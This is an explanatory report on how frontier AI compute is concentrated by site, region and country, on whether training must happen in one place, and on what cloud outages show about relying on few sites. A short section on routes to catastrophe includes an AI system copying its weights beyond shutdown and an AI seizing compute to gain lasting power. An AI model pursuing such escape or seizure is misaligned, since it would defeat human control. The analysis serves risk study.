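# Geographic concentration of frontier AI compute and catastrophic risk

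## How concentrated is frontier compute, and how could that bear on a catastrophe?

Frontier compute is the stock of specialized chips that AI companies use to train and run their most capable models. Its geographic concentration is the degree to which those chips are located in a few places. The largest AI data centers now need as much electricity as a mid-sized city. People who study AI risk disagree about whether such sites are a weak point or a safeguard. A handful of giant sites could fail together or attract an attack, but they are also hard to hide, so a government that wanted to monitor or halt AI development would know where to find them.

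These chips are used for training, which produces or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model for users or for the developer itself. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and about half to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks the hardware, money and data behind AI, and most public figures on this subject come from it. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable chips elsewhere. A map of chips therefore shows where computing capacity is, but not where any particular model is running.

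### Units and scales

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes as the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts other chips to H100e by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations per second, then dividing by the H100's rate, 1.979 × 10^15. For example, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* reports that the Lake Mariner site, which Anthropic uses, had 125,600 of Google's TPU v7 chips at the end of October 2026. Each has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so the site's capacity is 293,000 H100e.

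The H100-equivalent (H100e) unit is based on chips' rated specifications, but memory and the speed at which chips exchange data also matter, especially for inference. The capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Counting in H100e therefore probably understates the newest sites' capacity to run agents.

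How concentrated the chips look depends on whether they are counted by building, site, grid region or country. A single building can burn or lose its cooling. A site is a campus of buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart. Its buildings may depend on the same substation and gas turbines. A grid region is an area whose power stations and customers share one transmission network, so a single disturbance can reach the data centers of several rival companies. A country's government can regulate or commandeer every site in its territory, or bring those sites into a war.

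Concentration of ownership is distinct from concentration of location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, but it spreads its chips widely. Site records published by Epoch AI in June 2026 include thirteen operating Google sites, the largest with about 310,000 H100e. SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded as xAI and later merged into SpaceX, owned far less compute and had nearly all of it in Memphis, Tennessee. Unlike a tornado, a bad software update or a bankruptcy can affect everything one company owns, wherever it is.

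Chip manufacturing is concentrated elsewhere, in Taiwan. The credit insurer Allianz Trade counts reliance on the island's chip industry among the risks to the AI supply chain, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off the supply of new chips, but chips already installed would keep running.

### The largest sites

In late November 2026, Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, the capacity of the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Five of the sites are much larger than most of the others.

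| Site | Location | Chip owner | Known users | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | New Albany, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
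| Fairwater Atlanta | Atlanta area, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

The five largest sites together have about 4.85 million H100e. Calculating their share of the world's AI compute requires a world total for the same date. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running at that point if the lag between sale and start-up is one quarter, or 12 million if it is two. If the installed stock then grows at a rate of 2.6-fold a year for eleven months, it reaches about 38 million H100e with the shorter lag or 29 million with the longer one. On those totals, the five largest sites hold 13% to 17% of the world's AI compute, and Colossus 2 alone holds 4% or 5%.

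A cross-check using electricity gives a result in the same range. The five sites have 28% of the IT power in Epoch AI's database, and Epoch estimated on December 3, 2026 that the database covers 46% of the compute deployed worldwide. Multiplying the two gives the five sites 13% of worldwide compute. Both estimates rely on the same chip-sales figures, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. The 90% confidence interval for the 46% is also wide, from 30% to 79%, which corresponds to a share of 8% to 22% for the five sites.

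The database favors large, recent facilities, so the half it misses is not a random sample. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* explains that Epoch looks for facilities mostly in operation since 2024 and includes those that would reach roughly 100 MW at full build-out, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Smaller data centers are harder to find and could add up to a lot. Analysts count cooling units on satellite images, work out how much heat the units can remove, and use that to infer the power and then the number of chips. Amazon's standard buildings are a blind spot for this method because they show no obvious fans from above, though one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Even for a site that Epoch has studied, the power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, and the contracts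 that determine who uses which part of a site are often secret.

Shares calculated only from sites in the database therefore overstate concentration, because the missing sites are mostly small. The database's history is consistent with this, since later additions have each contributed less compute on average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the first version in November 2025, with 13 sites and about 15% of world compute. By September 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites with an estimated 44%. Thirteen more sites have since raised the estimate by two percentage points.

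Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, opened in 2024. Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips that September, and Colossus 2 had almost fifteen times as much 27 months later, in line with that trend. The record for power has doubled only every ten months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

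World supply has grown a little more slowly than the largest site. Epoch researcher Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest sites' share of the total has therefore risen, but gradually. At the end of 2025, the five largest sites held about 1.65 million H100e, or 10% of the 16 million then running, compared with 13% for November 2026, assuming the same installation lag.

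That climb may pause. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projects that no site will be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* projects that the site will reach 1.8 million H100e early that year. Several bigger campuses should follow in 2028, including Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at nearly 2.3 GW. Such projections change a lot. On October 30, 2026, Epoch cut the expected size of a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100e to 2.25 million.

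### States, regions and countries

Texas has 15 of the 99 tracked sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. The number of sites in a state is a poor guide to its capacity, though. The five largest sites are in five different states. Three of those states (Tennessee, Indiana and Georgia) are not among the five with the most sites, while Virginia has none of the five largest.

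Clusters that share local infrastructure can also cross state lines. Google's sites in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs are in one metropolitan area that spans two states. Around Columbus, Ohio, Meta's Prometheus is near three Google sites, in Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster. Together the four have roughly 1.3 million H100e by Epoch's 2026 figures, more than Abilene. Epoch counts them separately because it groups buildings into one site only if they are close together and share an owner or operator, but a blackout in central Ohio could hit both companies. The largest cluster of this kind is in Memphis, where Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 have about 1.75 million H100e.

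Compute is much more concentrated at the level of countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026, using customs records, that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The European Union has less than 5%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) observed in June that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle.

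Their explanation is speed. A typical large project takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 42 months in Germany. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million, more than it would lose if the price of electricity doubled. By this reasoning, the American share could shrink if permits and grid connections slowed down. The United Arab Emirates was slightly faster than the United States, at 22 months, not counting any delays from the war with Iran. Epoch projected in June that Stargate UAE, the OpenAI campus there, would reach 2 million H100e in 2028.

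Figures for China are less certain than the others. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems, and China discloses little. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute.

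The best-documented large Chinese site is Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which has 81,000 H100e and should reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Its capacity was 7% of Colossus 2's when Epoch published the study on November 6, and nearer 5% by the end of the month because Colossus 2 had grown. Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Epoch's June records put Alibaba's site in Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. A much bigger one may follow. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference, according to TechNode (2026).

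Although China's sites are smaller, its compute is not more dispersed relative to its national total. The smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. On that estimate, Zhangbei held 6% or 7% of China's compute, while New Carlisle held 3% or 4% of America's. The Chinese total is too uncertain to draw much from the difference, but these figures give no evidence that China has chosen to disperse its chips.

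### Single developers

National shares describe where chips are located, but many systems are open to remote users through cloud services, so *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns against inferring who uses a machine from its location. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. For some risks, the share of one developer's compute at a single site is more informative than national shares, and it can be many times higher than any site's share of world compute.

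xAI was the extreme case. At the end of 2025 its two Memphis sites had about 550,000 of the 600,000 to 700,000 H100e that the company used. Epoch AI later settled on a total of 615,000, which puts nine-tenths of the company's compute in one city. Anthropic had about 500,000 H100e at New Carlisle. Epoch at first put Anthropic's total at a million or more, then at 1.19 million in September 2026, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.7 million. On the central figure one campus in Indiana held about 42% of what Anthropic had.

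OpenAI's compute was more spread out. Abilene had about 250,000 of the company's 1.74 million H100e, or 14%. The Fairwater site near Atlanta, which OpenAI shares with Microsoft, had about 370,000, which would have been only about a fifth of OpenAI's total even if OpenAI had used all of it. The largest site in the world held about 3% of world compute at the time.

Both developers with concentrated compute, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, changed where they run their work in 2026, partly through the same deal. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. That leaves SpaceXAI doing most of its own work at one site, Colossus 2, instead of two, though it reportedly also has some smaller data centers in Portland and Georgia. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes a coding tool, so a fault there would now affect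 three companies.

Anthropic's compute, by contrast, has become less concentrated at a single site. New Carlisle grew to 818,000 H100e by October 19, but Anthropic also has about 280,000 at Colossus 1, 293,000 at Lake Mariner, and at least 380,000 at two Amazon sites in Mississippi. New Carlisle makes up 46% of the total across these sites, but its share of all Anthropic's compute must be a good deal lower, because that total excludes Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 and whatever it rents from Google and others. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites imply that Anthropic's compute would roughly quadruple over 2026. If it has, New Carlisle's share is down to about a sixth.

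Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, so the models run in more places than the developers' own sites. These totals exclude the machines used for this, which might add another quarter to each developer's figure.

Measured concentration across the whole sector also depends on the denominator. The five American developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI) used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, well under half of the world's supply. The rest went to advertising systems and smaller AI companies, among others. The 1.65 million H100e at the five largest sites are 10% of all running AI chips but 27% of what those developers used, and the second figure is the better measure of how concentrated frontier compute is.

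### Routes from location to catastrophe

A high share of compute in one place is dangerous only if some chain of events could lead from it to a catastrophe, which here means deaths in the many thousands or more, or a lasting loss of human control over governments or AI systems. The destruction of Stargate Abilene, which cost an estimated $31 billion, would be a very large loss to its owners and lenders but not a catastrophe in this sense. People who worry about concentration and people who welcome it have five chains of events in mind that could lead to one.

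| Route | How location enters | Claimed effect of concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of AI services that people depend on | One fault or disaster disables much of a provider's capacity, and hospitals, utilities or other vital users have no substitute | Raises the risk |
| War over the sites | A rival state sabotages or bombs a site, to halt an AI project or to impose costs, and the conflict spreads | Disputed: exposed sites may invite an attack, or the threat of one may deter a reckless project |
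| Undetected development | A company or state builds a dangerous model without outsiders noticing | Lowers the risk, because very large sites are hard to hide |
| Failure to stop a dangerous system | Operators or governments must cut off every machine on which the system runs | Lowers the risk, if no copy runs elsewhere |
| Seizure of the sites | A faction, a foreign power or an AI system takes control of enough compute to gain lasting power | Disputed: there are fewer sites to capture, and also fewer to guard |

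For the loss of services, the most relevant figure is how much capacity a single provider has left after a failure, so a site's share of its developer's compute is more alarming than its share of the world's. OpenAI alone serves around a billion users. But the loss of a site that only trains models could go unnoticed by users for months, and the public data don't separate training sites from those that answer users' requests. The link between an outage and deaths is also the weakest part of the argument. People would die only if something like emergency medicine relied on the service and had no fallback, which can't be determined from chip counts.

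An Iranian Shahed drone has already struck an Amazon data center, and Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* likewise predicts that data centers will draw more attention from adversaries that want to harm a rival. But the strike hit a commercial cloud during a war that had other causes. The argument over deterrence is about a war that starts because of an AI project, which is the kind that could turn catastrophic.

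Large data centers are easier to detect because the chillers that remove heat from their chips are visible from orbit. Even so, Epoch has so far used public sources to find only about half of the world's AI compute. A developer that wanted to avoid detection would have a reason to divide its work among sites too small to attract attention, if training can be divided that way.

Stopping a dangerous system depends on how many places it is running, and a site's share of world compute is a very poor guide to that number. Colossus 2 could hold the only running copy of a model or one of thousands. If there is only one copy, a few operators can shut it down at a few sites. Once the weights have been copied to other machines, closing the largest site reduces capacity but leaves the system running.

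The risk of someone seizing AI compute depends mostly on which countries it is in. Because 72% of it is in the United States, a foreign power would have to fight the United States to take it. Someone who already controlled the American government would not face that obstacle, and most of the world's AI hardware would be subject to American law and police. Moving a campus from Ohio to Texas might help a great deal against a regional blackout, but it would not reduce the risk of seizure.

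## Must frontier training happen in one place?

Training on many chips alternates between separate work and joint updates. In data parallelism, the usual way to divide a run, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. The group then computes gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's parameters (the numbers in the weights file) that would make the model fit that share better. The groups average their gradients, make the same update to every copy and start the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through this cycle about 235,000 times.

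In synchronous training, no group of chips can start the next batch until all the groups have exchanged gradients. One slow link or broken chip therefore leaves the rest idle, as Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

Distance slows the exchange of gradients in two ways. Signals in glass fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a longer route adds delay even when there is little data to send. Long-distance links also usually have much less bandwidth (data carried per second) than the cables inside a building. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange of DeepSeek-V3's gradients would take eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

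Data parallelism still works better over long distances than other ways of dividing up training. A copy of a large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers also split each copy. Tensor parallelism, for example, divides single matrix multiplications among chips, which must exchange results many times within every training step. Nvidia advises against sending that traffic between data centers. For those links, it favors data parallelism or pipeline parallelism, which assigns different layers of the model to different chips.

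Microsoft's newest AI campuses, called Fairwater, follow the same hierarchy. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the 72 chips in a rack exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second, while connections between racks carry 0.1 terabytes (800 gigabits) per second. The buildings have two stories to shorten the cables between racks.

Only the chips that share one copy of a model need to be this close together, and they fill much less than a campus. A model with 72 trillion parameters, far larger than any whose size is public, would take up 144 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A Fairwater rack has 14 terabytes of memory. Even if the working data for training took up eight times as much memory as the model, one copy would fit in fewer than a hundred racks, and the largest sites have thousands.

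### Work that spreads easily

Inference doesn't require sites to exchange data. A group of chips with its own copy of the model can answer a request alone, so a provider can put such groups wherever it finds power. Users would hardly notice the distance, since a signal crosses a region in about 25 milliseconds and models often take seconds to begin an answer.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scored attempts, is nearly as flexible. Most of its computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. The machines that generate them need new weights from time to time and send back text and scores. In asynchronous training, they use weights that are two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for newer ones. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter is 8 terabits, which a 100 Gbps link can carry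 in 80 seconds. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on scattered hardware, trained the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2 this way over the public internet. More than 800 machines generated attempts, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights.

The remaining stage is pretraining, which comes first and teaches a model to predict text. Many current frontier models don't need a whole giant site for it. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. About 20,000 H100e, or 2.4% of Anthropic's capacity at New Carlisle, could do 10^26 operations in 100 days at 30% of their peak rate.

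The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Generating attempts during reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but even at 10% of peak the run would need only about 7% of the site. A reply to the post points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more. For the models under the threshold, though, the campus is so large because of everything else a developer wants to run, such as experiments, other models and inference, so splitting it into several smaller ones needn't slow the final training run.

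### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

A much larger pretraining run would be a harder test. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 operations, at least 500 times as many as most of the 2026 Claude models used, on a cluster that draws 10 GW. It divides the cluster among 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber joins the sites, which all exchange gradients after every batch.

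The model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 10 GW ÷ 196 kW per 72-chip rack | 51,000 racks |
| Useful computing rate | 51,000 × 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second × 30% | 5.5 × 10^21 per second |
| Length of run | 5 × 10^28 ÷ 5.5 × 10^21 per second | about 100 days |
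| Number of updates | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per batch | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | about 5 seconds |
| Data per exchange | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Time to send it | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second (Pbps) | 190 ms |
| Travel time | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 24 ms |
| Whole exchange | Sending plus travel, rounded up | about 220 ms |

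An exchange therefore takes less than 5% as long as the computation before it. Even if every chip sat idle during each exchange, a 100-day run would finish less than five days late. In practice, engineers can start sending some gradients before the chips have computed the rest, which would shorten the delay.

The network looks cheap too. Burying fiber costs about $53,000 per km, and the 120 fiber pairs needed for a 6 Pbps link add $6,700 per km, for a total of $290 million. Switches at the 23 sites add $120 million. Together these come to $410 million, less than half a percent of the $90 billion that the data centers would cost to build, not counting $150 billion for the racks of chips.

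The result is sensitive to the batch size. Beyond some point, adding text to a batch barely improves the update. Epoch estimates that point at 1.1 billion tokens, extrapolating from research on smaller runs, while DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million. The 10 GW cluster would finish a batch that small in 0.27 seconds, so a 220 ms exchange for each batch would make the run 80% longer unless engineers could overlap the exchange with computation.

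The cost estimate is probably too low. It covers trenches, fiber and switches, but not the optical transceivers at both ends of every channel. A 6 Pbps link has 7,500 channels of 800 Gbps, so a ring of 23 links needs about 345,000 transceivers. At an illustrative $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion and bring the network to about 4% of construction costs. Real spending also suggests a higher figure. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Those deals presumably cover much more than one training cluster, and even $10 billion would be only 11% of what Epoch's 23 data centers would cost to build.

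### Synchronous training between distant sites

Nobody has attempted a run like Epoch's, but synchronous training over such distances has worked on a smaller scale. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then repeated the run with half the chips in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split run was more than 96% as fast. A signal's round trip between the sites took 21 ms, twice as long as it would over 1,000 km of straight fiber. If Epoch's ring were equally indirect, an exchange would take about 240 ms instead of 220 ms.

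Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told the trade publication DCD that Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, "across multiple sites". He didn't disclose how many. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained the later Gemini 2.5 in two to four buildings close to one another.

Microsoft's most ambitious publicly described link is a dedicated fiber network between its Fairwater campus near Atlanta, which opened in October 2025, and a sister campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The campuses are about 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft announced the connection in November 2025, when the Wisconsin campus was still under construction. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported that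 the first data center there was complete by June 2026.

The distance is close to the one in Nvidia's test, so delay should not be an obstacle. Bandwidth is harder to judge. Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. If that figure counts each strand separately, as network operators' figures usually do, it is about a sixth of the strand length in Epoch's ring.

Microsoft describes Fairwater as a network of sites that supports a single job, and Russinovich argues that training now takes several data centers. His claim is hard to reconcile with the Claude figures, unless he means much larger models or all the work that goes into one. Neither of Microsoft's two accounts gives a measured speed for a run across both campuses or names a model trained that way. Data Center Frontier describes a looser arrangement, in which pretraining typically stays at one site while reinforcement learning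 and synthetic training data generation go wherever there is spare capacity.

### Training with rare exchanges

Another approach is to make sites exchange results less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in 2023. Each site, or learner, trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps without contacting the others. It then reports how far its parameters have moved from the shared starting point. With *M* learners, the average movement is

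Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m),

where θ_start stands for the shared parameters at the start and θ_m for those of learner *m* after its *H* steps. A second optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model, which every learner then adopts. The DiLoCo researchers went up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cuts traffic 500-fold, and lost only a little quality. A later version sends the model in fragments at different times, so that the traffic doesn't arrive in bursts.

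Learners in these versions still had to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google method that removes this wait. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from the learners and combines what it has once a minimum number of learners have sent theirs. In most experiments the minimum was one learner, after which the syncer waited briefly for the others. The syncer gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. If a learner fails, the others continue, and when it returns it copies the current state from a healthy learner.

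Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, announced the results in April. Some come from simulations and some from real training.

| Measure | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed across eight data centers | 198 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | Simulation |
| Useful work under heavy hardware failure | 27% | 88% | Simulation |
| Average benchmark score | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real training |
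| Speed across four US regions on 2 to 5 Gbps links | Baseline | More than 20 times faster | Real training |

The first two comparisons make the new method look somewhat better than it is. The bandwidth figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters, and 0.84 Gbps assumes that the learners compress their updates to 4 bits per number. Without compression the figure is 3.3 Gbps, still a sixtieth of the conventional one. For the failure test, Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds on average. The 27% is for a system that cannot continue without its broken chips. Conventional training that continues without them reached 58%, which is the fairer comparison with 88%.

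The real test across regions trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. The researchers call its speed comparison with a conventional run "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved bandwidth for the conventional run, as a company would for a serious one. Their experiments used about a thousand physical chips. The largest run whose length they give trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and took about 3 × 10^22 operations, roughly one three-thousandth of 10^26.

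It is less certain than the benchmark averages suggest that distributed training preserves model quality. According to Epoch AI, earlier DiLoCo research found that going from one learner to eight reduced model quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Douillard and colleagues found no such loss with eight learners and a slight one with 16, which they expect larger models and longer training to reduce. But scores for such small models are noisy enough that they could hide a moderate loss. After further training, their eight-learner model did worse than the conventional one on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4) and much better on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8).

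If the method works at frontier scale, the network would cost almost nothing. The simulated 5-billion-parameter model needed 0.17 Gbps with 5-second steps and compression. Scaling that in proportion to Epoch's 72 trillion parameters gives about 2.4 terabits per second, which would take three 800 Gbps channels instead of 7,500.

Spreading a synchronous run over more sites also makes it more likely to be interrupted, because a fault at any site or on any link can hold up all the others. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site has no backup generators for its AI chips and relies on grid power that is available 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of outage a year. If 23 sites each had that much outage and the outages never coincided, a synchronous run that stopped for each one would lose 20 hours a year, plus the time to restart. An asynchronous run would lose only the failed site's share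 of the work each time, equivalent to less than one hour a year for the whole cluster.

In both designs every site holds a full copy of the model, so destroying one site would reduce computing capacity but erase little training progress. The extra copies also give a thief more places to steal the weights from.

### Training over the public internet

Low-communication methods also let people pool small machines over ordinary internet connections. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest pretraining runs of this kind had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. But the compute used in these runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, the runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

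Epoch doubts that training networks run over the internet will match the frontier's compute this decade. It thinks the bandwidth problem can be solved but expects these networks to lack enough hardware. The largest active network at the time, Templar, ran at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about 1/300 of the capacity of the Fairwater Atlanta data center. The largest volunteer computing project, the protein simulation network Folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18, enough for a run of 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin miners have equipment worth about $30 billion, and a training network with the same investment could support a run of 3 × 10^27 operations. From these comparisons, Epoch infers that internet networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

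Kaplan's disclosure makes that forecast less reassuring. Epoch measured the gap against models such as xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If a frontier model can take fewer than 10^26, the gap is at least five times smaller. A network the size of Folding@home could do 10^26 operations in 16 months, and inspectors who look only for large sites could miss it. But the network would also need training methods as efficient as Anthropic's, many of which are secret, and dispersed training would produce a worse model for the same compute. Epoch roughly extrapolates that training over 10,000 machines would take six times as much compute for the same result, which would lengthen the 16 months to eight years.

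### Why companies still build large campuses

If distance is such a small obstacle, giant sites must be popular for other reasons. Epoch AI gives several, most of them to do with convenience. One campus needs one set of permits and one construction workforce. Its engineers don't have to schedule work or save progress across several regions, and no long-distance link can fail in the middle of a run. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run anything that a dispersed cluster can, while a new technique that needed constant communication might run only on a campus.

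The arguments for dispersal are mostly about electricity. American grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests for connections above 200 MW. Utilities hesitate to build lines for a single large customer that might go bankrupt, and even the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 or 7 GW over long distances. Smaller sites can use spare capacity where it exists. One study that Epoch cites found that existing American grids could support 76 GW of new data centers if the data centers cut back their power use for 22 hours a year. Microsoft says it put the second Fairwater campus so far from the first because of land and power.

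Epoch expects companies to get as much power as they can in one place and to split a cluster only when they have to. It predicts single sites of up to about a gigawatt and, above 10 GW in total, networks of sites that each use a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts. Colossus 2, at 1.2 GW, and the plans for 2.3 GW at Fairwater Wisconsin fit that pattern so far. Multi-site training of this sort won't do much to shrink the largest targets, because it connects giant campuses rather than replacing them with small ones.

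The concentration of training at gigawatt sites is therefore largely a choice. Chips have a technical need to be close together only up to the scale of a few buildings. Spreading training more widely would add a few percent to construction costs and up to 5% to the length of a synchronous run, if Epoch's batch sizes prove workable. A developer that used a low-communication method instead would need much less fiber but might need 50% more compute. The extra compute would occupy about 1% of New Carlisle for a model of 10^26 operations, but for Epoch's 10 GW run it would mean another 50 days on a cluster worth $240 billion.

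Time probably matters more to companies than any of these costs. The cost that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a year's delay to a single 100 MW data center exceeds Epoch's estimate for the entire 4,800 km network. A company will accept the extra engineering if it can get 23 small connections sooner than one large one, but so far the large sites have usually been quicker.

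## What do cloud outages show about relying on a few sites?

Cloud companies have run their services from many sites for years, so their outages are good evidence about which failures dispersal prevents. A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area, run as a unit. It usually contains several availability zones, which the company builds so that they shouldn't fail together. If one part breaks, software or engineers can move its work to a healthy part, which is called failover.

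Two large outages in the autumn of 2025 had different causes. A software fault disabled much of an Amazon cloud region in Northern Virginia without damaging any hardware. A fire in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed government computers, some of which held the only copy of their data.

### Northern Virginia, October 2025

The fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon cloud services use to keep track of their work. Programs find it by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly writes new lists of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the lists into effect, each running in a different availability zone so that the loss of one zone can't stop the updates.

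On the night of October 19, one Enactor was running unusually late with an old list. A second Enactor applied a much newer list and then started deleting outdated ones. The late Enactor had checked whether its list was current only once, when it started, so it overwrote the new list with the old one. The second Enactor's clean-up then deleted that old list, which left DynamoDB's regional address record empty at 11:48 pm Pacific time. No Enactor could repair it.

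Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 am. The outage lasted another twelve hours because other systems had fallen behind. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers must check in with each one every few minutes, and those checks depended on DynamoDB. When the database returned, the software tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts timed out. Amazon had no procedure for this problem. Engineers resolved it by 5:28 am, but a backlog of network settings then left newly started machines without working connections.

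Automatic failover made the next stage of the outage worse. Health checks wrongly classified some working equipment as faulty, so the failover software took capacity out of service. The connection errors eased only after engineers switched that software off at 9:36 am. Most services were normal by 2:20 pm, 14.5 hours after the outage began. Machines that were already running stayed up throughout, although Amazon's control software couldn't process changes to their state for part of the night.

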